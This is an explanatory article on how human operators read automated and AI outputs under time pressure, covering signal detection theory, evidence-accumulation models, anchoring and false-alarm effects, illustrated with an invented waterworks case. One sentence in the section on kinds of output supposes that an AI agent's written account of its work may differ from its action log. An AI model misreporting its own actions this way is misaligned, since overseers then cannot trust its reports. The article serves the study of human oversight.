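# How people interpret AI outputs and anomalies under time pressure

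## What does an operator read, and when is time short?

Operators watch the automated systems that power stations, hospitals, aircraft and computer networks rely on. They read a system's output and decide what to do about it, often within minutes and sometimes within seconds. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have examined such decisions for decades in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production. People who oversee AI systems now make the same decisions, including about systems that write up their own findings and carry out long series of actions.

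In an invented case, an alert sounds in the control room of a waterworks at 3:10 a.m. The screen shows a warning in red, "Chlorine pump 2: probable fault, 87%", and a recommendation to shut the treatment line. It also shows a four-sentence summary that a language model wrote from the sensor readings. The operator can click once to open a log of everything the control software did in the past hour. The flow gauge on the wall, which works independently of the software, looks normal. If the pump has failed, the operator has about a minute before under-treated water reaches the mains. Shutting the line over a false alarm would needlessly cut off water to part of the town.

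### Five kinds of output

The red line is an alert, a signal that something needs attention. The US Department of Transportation (2013), in guidance on cockpit equipment, uses the word broadly to cover warnings, cautions, advisories and messages. An alert gives little information beyond the location and urgency of the problem.

A recommendation is a proposed action, and it can be wrong even when the alert is right. For example, an alert that pump 2 is failing may be correct, but a recommendation to stop the line would be wrong if the sensible response is to start the standby pump and keep the line running.

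The 87% is a confidence score. It helps the operator only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 87 of every 100 events with that score turn out to be real faults. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, includes "valid confidence estimates" among the cues an operator can use. Nobody can check in one minute at night whether the estimate is valid, so someone must do so beforehand.

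The person or system that writes a report, such as the four-sentence summary, has already done part of the interpretation by choosing which readings matter and how to connect them. An action log lists what the system did, in order, so the reader has to do most of the interpretation. Logs matter most for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a series of actions with tools, because an agent's written account of its work may differ from the log.

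An operator can read a red line in a second, but an hour's log may take many minutes. Operators who are short of time therefore tend to skip the log first, even though they would often need it to check the summary.

### Noticing, understanding and acting

After a pump fails, the line may keep running because the operator overlooks the red line, mistakes it for a drifting sensor, or understands that the pump has failed but lacks the authority to order a shutdown.

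Regulators distinguish noticing a problem from responding to it, and some also treat interpretation as a separate step. In US civil aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022) ranks cockpit alerts by how soon the crew must know and how soon they must respond. A warning requires immediate awareness and an immediate response. A caution also requires immediate awareness, but the response can come later. In nuclear power, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission assesses human performance under five headings: detecting and noticing, understanding, decision-making, action, and teamwork. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the human-oversight rule of the EU's AI Act as consolidated on 27 July 2026, separately lists detecting anomalies, interpreting output correctly, and overriding or stopping a high-risk system.

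Gaube and colleagues break the steps down further. Monitoring succeeds only if the relevant information is available and the operator detects it and interprets it correctly. She can miss information that is shown too briefly. Her interpretation depends on her prior beliefs, her experience and how serious she thinks a mistake would be. To intervene, she then needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an action that still addresses the risk.

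A missed fault looks the same in an experiment's results whether the person failed to see it, understand it or act on it. Skitka dealt with this in *Automation*, a report to NASA on experiments with a simulated cockpit aid, by counting any response to an event, even a wrong one, as a sign that the participant had noticed it, and counting only the lack of a response as a miss. Many studies record only the final decision, so their results don't show which of the three failures occurred.

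### When time is short

People are under time pressure when they have less time than they would take to reach the same judgment unhurried. Suppose the waterworks operator would need four minutes to compare the log with the gauge and decide. She is under time pressure if she has one minute but not if she has ten, even though the alert is equally serious and she has a deadline in both cases.

The definition compares the time a task requires with the time available. Engineers who estimate the risk of human error use the same comparison. The NRC paid Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to look into ways of determining the probability that an operator's required time exceeds the time left before harm occurs. How much pressure people feel also depends on the two times. Ordóñez, Benson and Pittarello (2015), in *Time-pressure perception and decision making*, asked participants how much pressure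 they would feel in a task, given the time required and the time available. They tested three models of the answers, based on the ratio of the two times, the difference between them, and the relative difference. The relative difference fitted best, so being two minutes short presumably feels worse in a three-minute task than in an hour-long one.

People's sense of time pressure can also differ from how much time they have. In *Perceived time pressure and the Iowa Gambling Task*, DeDonno and Demaree (2008) gave 163 people a card-based learning task, telling one group that the allotted time was typically insufficient and the other that it was typically sufficient. *How much time to figure out how to get where?* (2025), a study of route planning, used three manipulations, which were less time, forced waiting and messages of urgency. Only the first directly shortens the time for the task, and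 an urgent message may not change it. Experiments on "time pressure" can therefore differ in what they did to people, and a finding about urgent messages may not hold for a real deadline.

*How time pressure disrupts inhibitory control* defines time pressure as the cognitive and emotional strain that comes from perceiving the time as insufficient. That definition suits a study of strain, but it works less well for studying operators, because a calm expert who has one minute for a four-minute check would not count as being under time pressure, even though her judgment may still suffer.

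Workload differs from time pressure, because a hard task can impose a heavy workload without a deadline. *Survey and Synthesis of State of the Art in Driver Monitoring* reports that the psychologists Hart and Staveland defined workload as the cost a person incurs to achieve a particular level of performance. *Research on the Applicability of Touchscreens in Manned/Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Cooperative Missions* varied time pressure and task difficulty separately and collected workload ratings. Both raised overall workload, but time pressure most increased the sense of being rushed, while difficulty most increased the sense of mental effort.

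"Stress" is the most ambiguous of these words. *German version of subjective methods for measuring activation, mental workload, and attention* explains that the international standard ISO 10075-1 uses "mental stress" for all the outside influences that affect a person mentally, and "mental strain" for their immediate effect on that person. By this definition, a deadline and a noisy room are both stress. Everyday English mostly uses "stress" for the strain. Time pressure is one cause of that strain. In *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, participants reported 42% less stress and 46% more confidence in their answers when the pressure fell from high to low. The NRC lists "time pressure and stress" as one of 20 influences on performance, separate from task complexity, interruptions and mental fatigue. Combining the two may be good enough for a risk analyst, but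 an experimenter has to separate them to find out whether people err because they ran out of time or because they were frightened.

Stakes are high when a mistake would have serious consequences. High stakes and time pressure can occur separately: a medical panel may take a week over a life-or-death decision, while a student in a laboratory may have two seconds to judge a dot on a screen. The waterworks operator faces both, as operators in real emergencies often do, so accidents are poor evidence for the effect of either alone.

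### Automation bias and framing

Automation bias is relying on a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. Skitka distinguishes two kinds of error it can produce. In an omission error, the operator misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, the flow at the waterworks drops, but no alert sounds and nobody looks at the gauge. In a commission error, the operator acts on a wrong output despite available evidence against it, for instance by shutting the line for a healthy pump while the gauge in front of her reads normal.

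Skitka's first experiment shows how researchers turn these definitions into counts. Eighty students performed simulated flight tasks, half of them with an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. Those with the aid knew that it could be wrong and that their gauges never were. A gauge in the red zone returned to normal after ten seconds, so a slow response was a miss. On six of 100 events the aid gave no prompt, and on six others it gave a wrong one. The students without the aid met the same six unprompted events, which let Skitka separate misses that came with the aid from ordinary inattention. (On the wrong prompts, students followed the aid about four times in six.)

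The definition of a commission error depends on what information was "available", which is hard to judge when time is short. An operator with one minute can read a gauge at eye level, but a contradictory entry 300 lines down in a log is available to her only in principle. If she cannot check, following a system that is right 19 times in 20 may be her best option. A wrong decision to follow the system is evidence of automation bias only if she could have found and used better information.

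A framing effect is a change in judgment caused by presenting the same information differently. "87% likely to be a fault" and "13% likely to be harmless" express the same estimate, but an operator might shut down the line after reading the first and wait after reading the second. A change in judgment is not a framing effect if it comes from new information. For example, a supervisor (someone with authority over the operator who interprets events for her) may mention that pump 2 has given trouble all week, and it may then be reasonable for the operator to change her judgment.

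### Signal detection theory

If operators raise more false alarms when hurried, they may be worse at telling problems from normal outputs, or they may be readier to call something a problem. Signal detection theory is the standard method for separating these explanations, and Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, call this separation the theory's major contribution to psychology.

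The theory starts from four outcomes. When a fault is real, "problem" is a hit and "no problem" is a miss. When the event is harmless, "problem" is a false alarm and "no problem" is a correct rejection. The hit rate is the share of real faults that the operator calls problems, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless events that she calls problems. These two rates cover all four outcomes, because the miss rate is one minus the hit rate and the correct-rejection rate is one minus the false-alarm rate.

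Each event gives the operator some amount of evidence of trouble. Real faults give more on average, but both kinds of event vary, so their two bell curves overlap. The operator says "problem" whenever the evidence exceeds a certain point, her criterion. Her sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

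The function z turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. Half the curve lies below 0, so z(50%) is 0; z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) about −1. A d′ of 0 means that the operator cannot tell faults from harmless events at all. For the criterion the formula is:

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A value of 0 means that she leans neither way. She needs less evidence to say "problem" when the value is negative, and more when it is positive.

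The following figures are invented for illustration.

| Operator's situation | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurried | 84% | 16% | about 2 | 0 |
| In a hurry | 69% | 31% | about 1 | 0 |
| Unhurried, after a warning to expect trouble | 93% | 31% | about 2 | about −0.5 |

For the unhurried operator, d′ is 1 − (−1) = 2, and c is 0 because the two z values cancel out. When she is hurried, the z values shrink to about 0.5 and −0.5, so d′ falls to 1 and c stays at 0. She is worse at telling faults from harmless events, but no more inclined to say "problem". After the warning, the z values are about 1.5 and −0.5, which gives a d′ of 2 and a c of −0.5. She tells faults from harmless events as well as she did when unhurried, but is readier to say "problem".

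The hurried operator and the forewarned one have the same false-alarm rate, 31%, for different reasons. False alarms alone don't reveal this difference, and hits alone would wrongly suggest that the warning had made the operator better at telling faults from harmless events. Out of 100 real faults and 100 harmless events, the warning lets her catch nine more faults but adds 15 needless alarms. Whether that is a good trade depends on how harmful a missed fault is compared with a needless shutdown, which is how high stakes enter the theory. Stanislaw and Todorov give a parallel from the courtroom, where instructions about reasonable doubt change jurors' willingness to convict but not their ability to tell guilty from innocent defendants.

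The remedy depends on whether sensitivity (d′) or the criterion (c) has changed. Factory inspectors often find fewer faulty items later in a shift, usually because their criterion has changed, according to Stanislaw and Todorov. Measures that correct the criterion would fail if the cause were lower sensitivity. More time or better evidence might restore lost sensitivity, while telling a hurried operator to be more careful would mostly change the criterion.

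The formulas assume that both curves are normal and equally wide. Researchers need graded ratings of certainty to check this, because yes-or-no answers are not enough. If the widths differ, a change in criterion alone can alter the calculated d′. Small numbers of events, which are often a problem in studies of rare failures, also make d′ hard to calculate. Someone who catches six faults out of six has a hit rate of 100%, whose z value is infinite. A common correction adds half a hit and one trial, so six out of six becomes 6.5 out of 7, or 93%. It adjusts the false alarms in the same way.

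*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to people who look for inaccurate and unfair AI outputs, and Gaube and colleagues treat the monitoring of AI in general as a signal detection task. The theory fits alerts, where the operator answers one question about one event, better than it fits written reports. A four-sentence summary may contain three true statements and a false one, so a researcher would have to split it into single claims and have the operator judge each before calculating d′.

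## How does time pressure change the way people weigh evidence?

Signal detection theory treats each event as having a fixed amount of evidence. In a control room, the amount depends on how long the operator looks, because she learns a little more from each glance at the gauge or the log. Evidence-accumulation models include time, so they can show what she loses by deciding early.

### The speed–accuracy trade-off

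People who decide faster generally make more mistakes, and *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) finds the same tendency in insects and rodents. The standard account is the drift diffusion model, which *The Drift Diffusion Model* (Krajbich, 2026) compares to a tug-of-war.

Suppose pump 2 at the waterworks has failed. The operator keeps a running total of the evidence, starting from zero. Signs of a fault push the total up and signs of normal running push it down. She correctly decides "fault" if the total reaches an upper boundary, +a, before a lower one, −a, and wrongly decides "no fault" if it reaches −a first. On average the total drifts towards +a at a rate v, which is higher when the evidence is clear or the operator is skilled. Random noise of strength s also moves the total up and down, because sensors flicker and people misread screens.

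An operator who faces a deadline can lower a, which means settling for less evidence. She reaches a boundary sooner, but the noise has less time to average out, so she is more likely to reach the wrong one. If the total starts midway between the boundaries, her chance of being correct is:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2va/s²))

*The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, by Bogacz, Brown and colleagues, gives this formula in terms of errors and gives the average decision time as (a/v) × tanh(va/s²). If v and s both equal 1 and the boundary, a, is 1.5, the operator is right 95% of the time and takes 1.36 units of time on average. With a boundary of 0.5, she is right 73% of the time and takes 0.23 units on average.

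If she is equally accurate on harmless events, her sensitivity (d′) falls from about 3.3 to 1.2 because she has collected less evidence. The evidence is as clear as before and she reads it just as well, so a drop in d′ under time pressure doesn't prove that haste has impaired anyone's perception.

Brain recordings give the model some support. Krajbich describes experiments by the neuroscientist Michael Shadlen in which monkeys judged which way a cloud of flickering dots was moving. Activity in neurons that control eye movements rose faster when more of the dots moved together, and it reached the same level just before each decision.

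### Machine advice as a head start

Now suppose that the operator sees the machine's recommendation before anything else. One simple way to represent its influence is to start her total a distance z towards the answer that the machine names. (This z is a distance and has nothing to do with the z function in the formula for d′.) Her chance of being correct becomes:

P(correct) = [1 − exp(−2v(a ± z)/s²)] / [1 − exp(−4va/s²)]

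The sign is plus when the advice is right and minus when it is wrong. A head start of 0.4 gives these results:

| Boundary | No advice | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide (a = 1.5) | 95% | 98% | 89% |
| Narrow (a = 0.5) | 73% | 97% | 21% |

The head start covers about a quarter of the distance to the wide boundary but four-fifths of the distance to the narrow one. The hurried operator therefore follows wrong advice 79% of the time, even though her own evidence still points against it.

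Whether the advice helps her overall depends on how often it is right. With the wide boundary, right advice raises her accuracy by 2.7 percentage points and wrong advice lowers it by 6.1. With the narrow boundary, the figures are 23 and 52. In both cases, wrong advice lowers her accuracy about 2.2 times as much as right advice raises it, so the machine has to be right about 69% of the time before its advice improves her accuracy overall. Haste increases both the gain and the loss but doesn't change this break-even point, because the ratio of loss to gain is exp(2vz/s²), which doesn't depend on the boundary, a.

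For example, an aid that is right 85% of the time raises a hurried operator's accuracy from 73% to 85%, but an unhurried operator's only from 95% to 97%. An aid that is right 60% of the time lowers the hurried operator's accuracy from 73% to 66% and the unhurried operator's from 95% to 94%.

Krajbich explains that, in Bayesian terms, the starting point represents what a person believes before she looks at the evidence. A head start of 0.4 suits someone who believes that the machine is right 69% of the time. If the machine is right less often, its advice lowers her accuracy. At exactly 69%, she still benefits by deciding sooner. Her average time falls from 1.36 to 1.21 units with the wide boundary and from 0.23 to 0.08 with the narrow one.

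### What the model leaves out

All these percentages are calculated, and nobody has measured them in a control room. The calculations rest on the assumptions that time pressure changes only the boundary and that advice changes only the starting point.

Experiments largely confirm that time pressure lowers the boundary. In *Dynamic control of decision and movement speed in the human basal ganglia*, people with Parkinson's disease and healthy volunteers needed less evidence when the instructions stressed speed, but their drift rates did not clearly change. *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot* also found a lower boundary under greater time pressure, and a starting point closer to "shoot".

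Haste may also affect the drift rate. *Vision for the blind* lists six studies in which instructions to be fast lowered it, as if people got worse evidence as well as less of it. In *Dissociable mechanisms of speed-accuracy tradeoff during visual perceptual learning*, where participants judged the direction of moving dots, the drift rate fell only early in training, while the effect on the boundary lasted. *Time pressure changes how people explore and respond to uncertainty* used a different accumulation model and found higher drift rates under time pressure. If haste does lower the drift rate, it also lowers the break-even point. Halving the drift rate, v, would bring that point down from 69% to 60%, because an operator who reads her own instruments badly loses less by following mediocre advice.

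The boundary may also shrink while a person is deciding. In *Dynamic combination of sensory and reward information under time pressure*, accuracy was lower under greater time pressure, even among decisions that took equally long. In simulations, a lower fixed boundary could produce this result, and a shrinking boundary or a growing sense of urgency made it stronger.

A time limit can hurt performance even when it is generous. In *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?*, people solved fewer pattern puzzles with a 20-minute limit than with no limit, although most could comfortably finish in that time. They were also less confident in their answers. Perhaps people who know they are being timed settle for less evidence than they have time to gather.

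The idea that advice gives one answer a head start is more doubtful. *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling* (Strickland, Boag and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which people judged whether two aircraft were on course to pass too close to each other. In its model, a recommendation can change how fast evidence builds up. When the aid was no better than the participants, its advice mostly slowed the build-up of evidence for the opposite answer. When the aid was more reliable than they were, they also counted the advice itself as evidence. *Automated decision aids* reports a similar difference between aids of low and high reliability, and people who trusted the aid more gave its advice more weight as evidence.

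This changes the predicted effects of haste. Suppose that right advice adds 0.5 to the drift rate, wrong advice subtracts 0.5, and neither shifts the starting point. Wrong advice then lowers accuracy from 95% to 82% with the wide boundary and from 73% to 62% with the narrow one, so it harms the hurried operator slightly less. The break-even point falls from 79% with the wide boundary to 56% with the narrow one. Under these assumptions, a hurried operator would benefit from following some aids that an unhurried one should ignore.

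It is hard to tell from data which version is correct. *Knowing When to Move* (2026), a review of accumulation models of behaviour in traffic, warns that the starting point, drift and boundary can trade off against one another when researchers estimate them. A model that starts closer to the boundary may fit the same choices about as well as one with a faster drift.

The source of the advice may also change how cautious people are. Van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, asked 46 people to accept or reject advice about fractures in X-ray images. They took 90 milliseconds longer when they believed the advice came from an AI rather than from other people, but they agreed with both kinds of advice about equally often. In the best-fitting model, the delay came from a higher boundary for AI advice, meaning that participants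 needed more evidence before deciding.

All these tasks differ even more from work in a control room. The drift diffusion model covers choices between two options, and *Evidence accumulation in a complex task* (Palada, Neal and colleagues, 2016) reports that researchers developed the standard versions of such models for choices that take about a second. An operator with a minute has to decide where to look, and she may realise halfway through that she has been asking the wrong question. Psychologists have described several processes that matter over these longer periods.

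### Looking at less of the evidence

People under stress often attend to fewer things, usually those that seem most important, which psychologists call narrowing of attention. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) lists it among the reasons why decisions get worse under time pressure. Narrowing can be useful if an operator ignores only irrelevant details, but it is dangerous if she stops looking at a wall gauge that contradicts the screen.

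*Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021) measured how much of each image people looked at under time pressure. Forty-five novices searched X-ray images of bags for guns and knives, with either five or ten seconds per bag. They saw the whole image for a fifth of a second, then had to use the mouse to move a window that showed about 6% of it at a time. The five-second group detected fewer weapons. They also uncovered less of the image, but only when the bag contained no weapon.

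This makes sense because a person can stop searching after finding a knife, but has to search everything to be sure there is no weapon. Haste therefore weakens "all clear" judgments in particular. The experiment also counted running out of time as an answer of "no weapon", which made the effect worse. Many real systems have a similar default, such as the waterworks line that keeps running if the operator does nothing.

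The experiment can't show that stress narrowed anyone's attention, because even a calm person would uncover less in five seconds than in ten. To show narrowing, a researcher would have to find that hurried people dropped some kinds of information more than others. The danger for the operator is much the same either way, because she may judge the pump without having seen the gauge.

### Anchoring

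In a 1974 demonstration, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median answer was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65, although everyone could see that the number came from a wheel.

One explanation is that people start from the first number and adjust away from it, which takes effort, and that they stop too soon. Swaroop and colleagues treat an AI recommendation as this starting point, or anchor, and expect people under time pressure to stop adjusting even earlier. This resembles the head start in the accumulation model, where the starting point also matters less to someone who keeps collecting evidence. However, the anchoring explanation applies to estimates on a scale as well as to choices between two answers.

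*Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people anchor less on a model's prediction when they have more time. Participants saw predictions from a simple statistical model and had more time on some trials than on others. The researchers measured anchoring by how often a participant's final answer matched the model's. Participants might also agree because the model is right, so the measure works only on cases where they know enough to give a different answer. Swaroop and colleagues report that, with more time, participants' answers in this experiment reflected their own knowledge more and the model's prediction less.

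In 1997, the psychologists Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler proposed instead that an anchor brings to mind facts that fit it. An operator who reads "probable fault, 87%" might remember the pump's past failures and forget the times when the sensor was faulty. If this explanation is right, extra time helps mainly when the operator uses it to look for reasons the diagnosis could be wrong.

### Recognising a familiar pattern

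In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed experienced fire commanders about decisions they had made at fires. The commanders said they rarely compared options, though Klein had expected them to compare a few. They recognised the fire as one of a familiar kind, so they knew what to expect and what usually worked. If there was time, they imagined carrying out the first action that came to mind, and looked for another only if they foresaw a problem. Klein called this recognition-primed decision-making.

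Interviews are weak evidence of how people decide, since a commander may remember a decision as smoother than it was. Chess allows a firmer test because experts can rate each move afterwards. In a 1988 paper, Roberta Calderwood, Klein and Beth Crandall compared games at normal speed with blitz games, in which players had only seconds for each move. Move quality fell less in blitz for strong players than for weaker ones, as one would expect if the strong players relied more on recognition.

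The same advantage can appear as a higher drift rate in the accumulation model. An expert whose drift rate is 3 instead of 1 would be right 95% of the time even with the narrow boundary of 0.5. But this holds only while she recognises the right pattern. She would quickly and confidently misjudge a new kind of failure that looked like an old one.

### Fitting new data to an existing explanation

Klein and his colleagues later developed the data/frame account of how people make sense of events over a longer period. A frame is an explanation that ties observations together, such as "the sensor on pump 2 is drifting". A person forms a frame from a few early observations, and it then influences what she looks for and counts as relevant. When an observation doesn't fit, she may doubt the frame and look for a better one, or keep the frame and explain the observation away.

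Suppose the waterworks operator has decided that the drifting sensor is to blame, and a second instrument then shows low chlorine in the water. This should make her doubt her explanation, but she may instead conclude that both instruments are faulty, especially if they share a cable. With a minute left, she has little time to work out what else she would see if the pump had failed. In 1988 the crew of the US warship Vincennes mistook a climbing airliner for an attacking fighter, and investigators later considered whether the crew had made this kind of mistake.

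*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) provides related evidence, although it did not test Klein's account. Participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells on tissue slides, first alone and then with an AI's prediction. They moved closer to the AI's figure when it was already near their first estimate. The paper calls this confirmation bias, but it may also be partly sensible, because if a person's first estimate is reasonably good, an AI figure far from it is more likely to be wrong. The tendency was somewhat weaker under time pressure, with a coefficient of 0.56 compared with 0.65 without it, so in this task time pressure did not make people favour predictions that agreed with their first estimate more strongly.

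### Kahneman and Klein on expert intuition

Klein admired experts' quick judgments, but Kahneman had reasons to distrust them. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman helped pick candidates for officer training by watching them solve a problem in a group. He and his colleagues felt sure of their forecasts, which turned out to be hardly better than guesses. He also knew of many studies in which simple statistical formulas predicted outcomes at least as well as experienced clinicians did.

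Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein spent several years trying to settle their disagreement about expert intuition, and published the result in 2009 as *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise: A Failure to Disagree*. Much of the dispute came from their having studied different kinds of experts. Klein had worked with firefighters and nurses, and Kahneman with people who made long-range forecasts or picked shares. They agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust when the environment is regular enough for available cues to indicate what will happen, and when the expert has had long practice with good feedback to learn those cues. They also agreed that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether her intuition deserves trust, since people can feel just as sure when neither condition holds.

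A control room may be predictable enough for an operator to learn its patterns, but give her too few chances to learn them. Pumps follow regular physical laws, so an experienced operator could in principle learn to recognise a failing one at a glance. But real failures are rare, and if the day shift repairs a pump without telling her what was wrong, she learns nothing from that failure. A software update can also change which events trigger an 87% warning. Her experience with earlier warnings would then be a poor guide, and she might not know it.

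## How do people respond to alerts that are often false?

Real faults are so rare in most control rooms that even an accurate detector produces mostly false alerts. Suppose that the waterworks software examines 10,000 events in an eight-hour shift, and that 10 of them are real faults. It flags 95% of the faults and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless events, which gives these averages per shift:

| | Real faults | Harmless events | Total |
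|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 9.5 | 199.8 | 209.3 |
| No alert | 0.5 | 9,790.2 | 9,790.7 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

Fewer than 5% of the 209 alerts are real, even though the detector's d′ of 3.7 is higher than that of any operator in the earlier examples. Harmless events outnumber faults by 999 to one, so a 2% false-alarm rate produces 21 times as many false alerts as real ones.

The detector's positive predictive value, the share of its alerts that are real, is 4.5%, and its negative predictive value, the share of events without an alert that have no fault, is 99.995%. Both depend on the base rate of faults. If a storm raised the number of faults from 10 to 1,000 in 10,000 events, 84% of the same detector's alerts would be real, and one in 177 events without an alert would be a missed fault, instead of one in about 20,000. An operator who had learned on quiet nights to doubt the alerts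 would then doubt them far too much.

### Why ignoring alerts can be reasonable

With 209 alerts in eight hours, the operator has about 2.3 minutes for each if she does nothing else. If a proper check takes four minutes, she can check at most 120 and leaves at least 89 unchecked. Unless she can tell which alerts look more serious, those 89 will include about four real faults.

If 95% of alerts are false, a person who ignores one has a 95% chance of being right. But after 15 ignored alerts, the chance that at least one was real is about even. If one was real, an investigator who later looked only at that alert might call the person careless, although nothing had distinguished it from the other 14.

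She could instead shut the line at every alert without checking, but that would be worthwhile only if a missed fault did more than 21 times as much harm as a needless shutdown. Checking every alert is worthwhile if a missed fault is worse than spending the time on 22 checks, which seems likely when the fault could affect a town's drinking water. She therefore has good reason to check every alert, but not enough time. People who must approve an AI agent's actions one by one may face a similar problem.

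A less sensitive setting on the detector could help her catch more faults. Suppose the designers raise its criterion until it wrongly flags only 0.2% of harmless events. If its d′ stays the same, it flags 79% of the faults and produces about 28 alerts per shift. She can check all of them and catch about eight faults. With the original setting, the detector flagged more faults, but she had time to find only five or six.

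### Compliance and reliance on silence

An operator can trust a detector by acting on its alerts and by turning to other work while it is silent. Joachim Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004) calls the first response compliance and the second reliance. "Reliance on silence" is a clearer name for the second, because "reliance" can also mean the weight a person gives to any machine output.

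In theory, false alarms should reduce only people's compliance with alerts, and misses should reduce only their reliance on silence. The waterworks operator would then doubt each alert but rarely inspect a pump that the software has not flagged.

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this with 32 students, who used a joystick to track a moving target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge left its safe range in 40 of 80 half-minute trials. One group had no aid, and the other three each had an aid of different quality that gave voice alerts.

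| Aid | Failures flagged (of 40) | False alarms (of 40) | Students' response time to flagged failures | Students' d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.91 s (same failures, no alert) | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0.41 s | 3.20 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 1.69 s | 2.04 |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 0.37 s | 2.61 |

As expected, students whose aid missed most failures responded to its few alerts as fast as students with the perfect aid did, but tracked the target less well because they were also watching the gauge.

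False alarms did more damage than the theory predicts. They slowed the response to real alerts, and students with this aid were worse at telling failures from normal readings than students with no aid. Their tracking was also worse before any alert had sounded, although this aid never missed a failure and they could have ignored the gauge until an alert sounded. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are easier to notice than misses, so people may conclude that the aid is unreliable and stop trusting it even when it is silent.

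Students in the false-alarm group may instead have looked at the gauge early to prepare for an alert they expected at any moment. They heard one in 72 of 80 trials, always between the fifth and twelfth second. Dixon and colleagues doubt this explanation because the group responded slowly, but the gauge required mental arithmetic, so an early look may not have saved much time. Each group also had only about eight students.

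*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) found no such spillover in a simulated chemical plant. When participants could check the machine's output, the group with the largest share of false alarms relied on silence the most, which was appropriate because silence was correct 98% of the time for them. It is therefore unsettled whether false alarms reduce reliance on silence, but they reduced compliance in both experiments.

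### The "cry wolf" effect

After many false alarms, people respond to later ones more slowly or not at all, which researchers call the "cry wolf" effect. *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) measured it in 138 students who heard alarms while doing a demanding task. Depending on the condition, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students responded roughly as often as they expected alarms to be true, which is called probability matching. The rest responded to all alarms or to none.

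Probability matching lowers accuracy if people have no way to tell true alarms from false ones. When 75% of alarms are true, someone who responds to all of them is right 75% of the time, while someone who matches by responding to a random 75% is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). When 25% are true, ignoring every alarm is right 75% of the time and matching is again right 62.5% of the time. But the most accurate strategy may not be the safest, because ignoring every alarm is dangerous if one missed fault can poison people.

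A group's average can look like probability matching even if many of its members do something else. In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, 56 students decided whether to rework containers of chemicals that an alarm had flagged, without being able to check the contents. The share of true alarms was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, depending on the group. Average response rates rose with that share, much as matching would predict. But of the 35 students in the three groups where at most half the alarms were true, 16 ignored more than 90% of alarms, 16 responded to some and ignored others, and three responded to virtually all.

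In the second experiment, 80 other students could check each container, which took about eight seconds and interrupted their other task. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when only 10% of alarms were true, students checked nearly all of them and made the right decision 98% of the time. When 70% were true, they were right only 82% of the time, because they more often responded without checking.

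Some of this checking was probably excessive. Students gained two points for a correct decision about a container and lost two for a wrong one. When 10% of alarms were true, checking an alarm therefore earned them an average of 0.4 points more than ignoring it. A check took eight seconds, in which they could have earned about one point on the other task, judging by the pace of students in the first experiment. They seem to have been more reluctant to miss a fault than the points justified, as a good operator in a real plant might be.

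Checking was still common in a third experiment, where it took 14 seconds. In a fourth, a heavier workload did affect the result. Students in these experiments never had to rush a check once they had started it. An operator who has no time to check can only guess which alarms are real, as the first group did.

### Fatigue or a reasonable response

People often blame ignored alerts on "alarm fatigue", a term that covers two different problems. An operator may be so worn out by alerts, or so used to them, that she no longer takes them in, which rest would help. Or she may be paying attention but have learned that most alerts aren't worth her time, which rest wouldn't change.

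The results from the simulated chemical plant fit learning better than fatigue. The detector's hit and false-alarm rates imply about 73 alarms per 100 containers for the group with 90% true alarms and about 42 for the group with 10%. Yet the first group responded to almost all of its alarms, while the second ignored most of them. The difference between the groups grew with practice, whereas fatigue should have reduced responses in both. A button for checking containers also removed the cry-wolf effect, which would have been unlikely if exhaustion had caused it. However, the students worked in two blocks of about 13 minutes, which may have been too short to produce the fatigue that could build up over a night shift.

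In a real workplace, a record showing that staff dismissed 90% of alerts would fit either explanation. Researchers would need to change the alerts or the working conditions and see what happened:

| Change or observation | Fatigue predicts | A reasonable response predicts |
|---|---|---|
| More alerts, with the same share real | She responds to a smaller share | No change, if she still has time to check them |
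| A larger share real, with the same number of alerts | Little change | She responds to more of them once she knows |
| A rest break | She responds to more of them | No change |
| Which alerts she ignores | Strong and weak ones alike | Mostly weak ones |

The first comparison works only if the operator has time to spare. Otherwise, extra alerts leave less time for each, so even a fresh operator has to skip more of them. Researchers could also ask the operator what an ignored alert was about. If she can answer, she noticed it and decided not to act.

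### How reliable must an aid be?

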